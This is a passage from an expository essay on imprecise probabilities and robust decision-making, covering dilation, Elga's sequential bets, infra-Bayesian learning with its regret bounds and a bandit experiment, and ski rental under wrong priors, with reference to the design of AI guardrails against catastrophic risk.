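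Walley was not troubled by the problem. He thought that a model of complete ignorance should be useless in practice, and that slightly smaller sets can learn. For example, the imprecise beta model with s = 2 starts with a probability range of 0 to 1 for the next trial, but it excludes priors that would need thousands of trials to shift. Excluding them is sensible, but it needs a justification other than the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia is a general problem for anyone who admits every prior compatible with the evidence.

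Another reply is to change the update rule so that the agent drops any prior that gave the data a much lower probability than the best prior did. If the cut-off is a tenth of the best prior's probability, the agent in the example would drop its first prior after about 2,300 clean trials, and its range would then start to narrow. But someone has to choose the cut-off, just as the designer of a Bayesian guardrail has to choose α.

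### Evidence that widens the range

Evidence can also make a range wider, an effect called *dilation* that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. Suppose an operator knows that a valve is open with probability 1/2. A light shows "open" or "closed", but she has no idea whether its wiring is correct or reversed. Under a prior that gives correct wiring a probability of q, the probability that the valve is open becomes q once the light shows "open". If her set of priors includes every q from 0 to 1, her probability widens from exactly 1/2 to that whole range. The same happens if the light shows "closed".

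The philosopher Roger White used a puzzle with this structure to argue against imprecise probabilities. The operator knows in advance that she will end up with the full range whatever the light shows, so it seems odd for her to start at exactly 1/2. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that every prior in the set updates correctly, and that the two outcomes leave her with different sets even though the ranges match. For example, a prior with q at 0.9 ends at 90% in one case and 10% in the other. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that effects similar to dilation arise in a much broader class of theories than those that use sets of priors.

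These replies defend the operator's beliefs, but her decisions are harder to defend. Suppose starting a pump gains 12 if the valve is open and loses 10 if it is closed. Before she sees the light, starting the pump has an expected value of 1. After she sees it, the expected value under the worst prior is −10, so under maxmin she leaves the pump off. If she can foresee this, she should give up as much as 1 to avoid seeing the light. An agent with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Reluctance to look is a serious fault in a system meant to detect hazards.

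### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argues that agents with ranges of probabilities can also go wrong when no new evidence arrives. An agent is offered two bets on whether it will rain, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If the agent's probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, the average value of bet A lies between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Levi's and Walley's rules permit the agent to refuse both bets and end up with nothing.

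Under one possible repair, refusing bet A should narrow the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, so that it then accepts bet B. Elga replies that by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make people more confident of rain, although they have learned nothing about the weather. Another repair requires the agent, when it refuses bet A, to plan to accept bet B and then keep to that plan. Elga objects that an agent who cares only about money has no reason to treat bet B differently because of an earlier refusal.

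Levi accepted that his rule permits both refusals. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that a maxmin agent who looks ahead will take both bets. The agent foresees that if it accepts bet A it will also accept bet B and gain a certain $5, and that if it refuses A it will also refuse B and gain nothing. But he adds that maxmin can still require an agent to pay to avoid information.

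The escape works only for an agent that looks ahead. A guardrail that checks one action at a time could block two actions that are risky separately but safe together.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built a theory of learning based on sets of this kind since 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a response to misspecification. A hypothesis in this theory can constrain part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might be that an action does harm at most once in 1,000 uses in clear weather, while the risk in fog could be anything. This can be true even if nobody understands fog, and an agent that plans for the worst case under it won't take the action in fog. The agent still needs a true constraint among its hypotheses, but that is much easier to supply than a true and complete model. The agent isn't protected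 in this way if all its hypotheses treat fog and clear weather alike.

The update rule keeps something that Bayes' rule throws away. Each member of the set is a weighted probability distribution together with a number called the *offset*. After an observation, the agent does the following:

1. It removes from each distribution the histories that the observation has ruled out.
2. It adds to each offset the reward that this member expected from those histories.
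3. It rescales the set so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1.

It then rates each plan by its lowest value, including the offset, under any member of the set. If the set has only one member, this reduces to Bayes' rule.

In the valve example, this rule removes the reason to avoid the light. Suppose the operator planned to start the pump whatever the light showed, and it shows "open". Before rescaling, under the prior that gives correct wiring probability 1, starting the pump now is worth 6, and the offset for the histories in which the light showed "closed" is −5. Under the prior that gives reversed wiring probability 1, these values are −5 and 6. Starting the pump is therefore worth 1 in total under both priors and every prior in between. Leaving it off is worth −5 in total under the first prior, so she starts the pump as planned.

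Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved how quickly such an agent can learn. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary who knows the history may choose among them every time. *Regret* here is the gap between the best average reward that the true hypothesis guarantees and the reward the agent earns. In one setting, the agent faces T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A possible actions. Its total regret is at most of order

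H × √(S³ × A × T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, the agent needs about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and about 1,000 times as many under the old one.

Appel and Kosoy's general forecasting algorithm still uses a prior. It simulates a betting market with one bettor per hypothesis, and the bettors' starting wealth serves as the prior. If all bettors start with equal wealth, the bound on total forecasting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. At 95% confidence, the bound is 10.6 for 1,000 hypotheses and 17.5 for a million.

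However, the learning algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could achieve the same dependence on T. The setting also resets with every episode, so the bound does not cover a harm that prevents all future episodes.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. They tested it on a two-armed bandit whose arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also sometimes loses 1,000. The agent planned for the worse case without assigning a probability to the world being risky. Regret in the table is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true world.

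| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent did about 60 times worse than the cautious infra-Bayesian agent. But when nearly all worlds were safe, caution multiplied the median regret by about 100, because the infra-Bayesian agent kept choosing the worse arm. A less extreme prior might have served the Bayesian agent just as well. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off in about 1% of pulls, so any prior probability above about 4% on risky worlds would make the trapped arm look worse than the other.

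The true world was also always among the agent's hypotheses, so this experiment tests the effect of a wrong prior and not the effect of missing hypotheses, which motivated the theory. The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and only decisions without lasting consequences. Its regret still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues are working on problems with several steps.

### What a wrong prior costs a skier

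For ordinary problems, researchers can measure how much a wrong single prior worsens decisions. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2025) studies a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. The Bayesian skier buys on the first day that the expected remaining rental reaches 100. With the right prior, the skier paid about 2% more than someone who knew the season's length in advance.

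Kang and colleagues then distorted the prior. The skier's costs rose by 5.3% on average and by 18.7% at worst, when the prior's mean was extremely wrong. Errors in its spread or shape hardly mattered. They explain that these results come from cases where the expected season is longer than 100 days. A skier who expects 200 days and one who expects 300 both buy skis at once, so the error doesn't change the decision. Errors matter more near the point where the decision changes. When the season lasted exactly 100 days and the skier had only one noisy forecast, costs were 12% above the minimum if the forecast was right on average and 43% above if it was twice as high as it should have been.

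The skier can tolerate such errors because the possible loss is bounded. Seasons in the study never exceed 500 days, so renting throughout can waste at most 400, and buying on the first day can waste at most 99. A skier with no prior can rent for 99 days and then buy, and will always pay less than twice the minimum. The skier also learns how long each season was. Kang and colleagues prove that when the skier updates the prior after every season, the average excess cost per season shrinks towards zero.

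Catastrophic harm has neither of these protections. In the opening example, the agent that gave the worse hypothesis a probability of only 1% acted to gain 1 at the risk of losing 10,000. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, each use loses 9 on average. If the possible loss is a million and the agent still acts, the average loss is 999 per use, and nothing in the method limits how large it can get. If the first error is irreversible, the agent also has no later chance to use a better prior.
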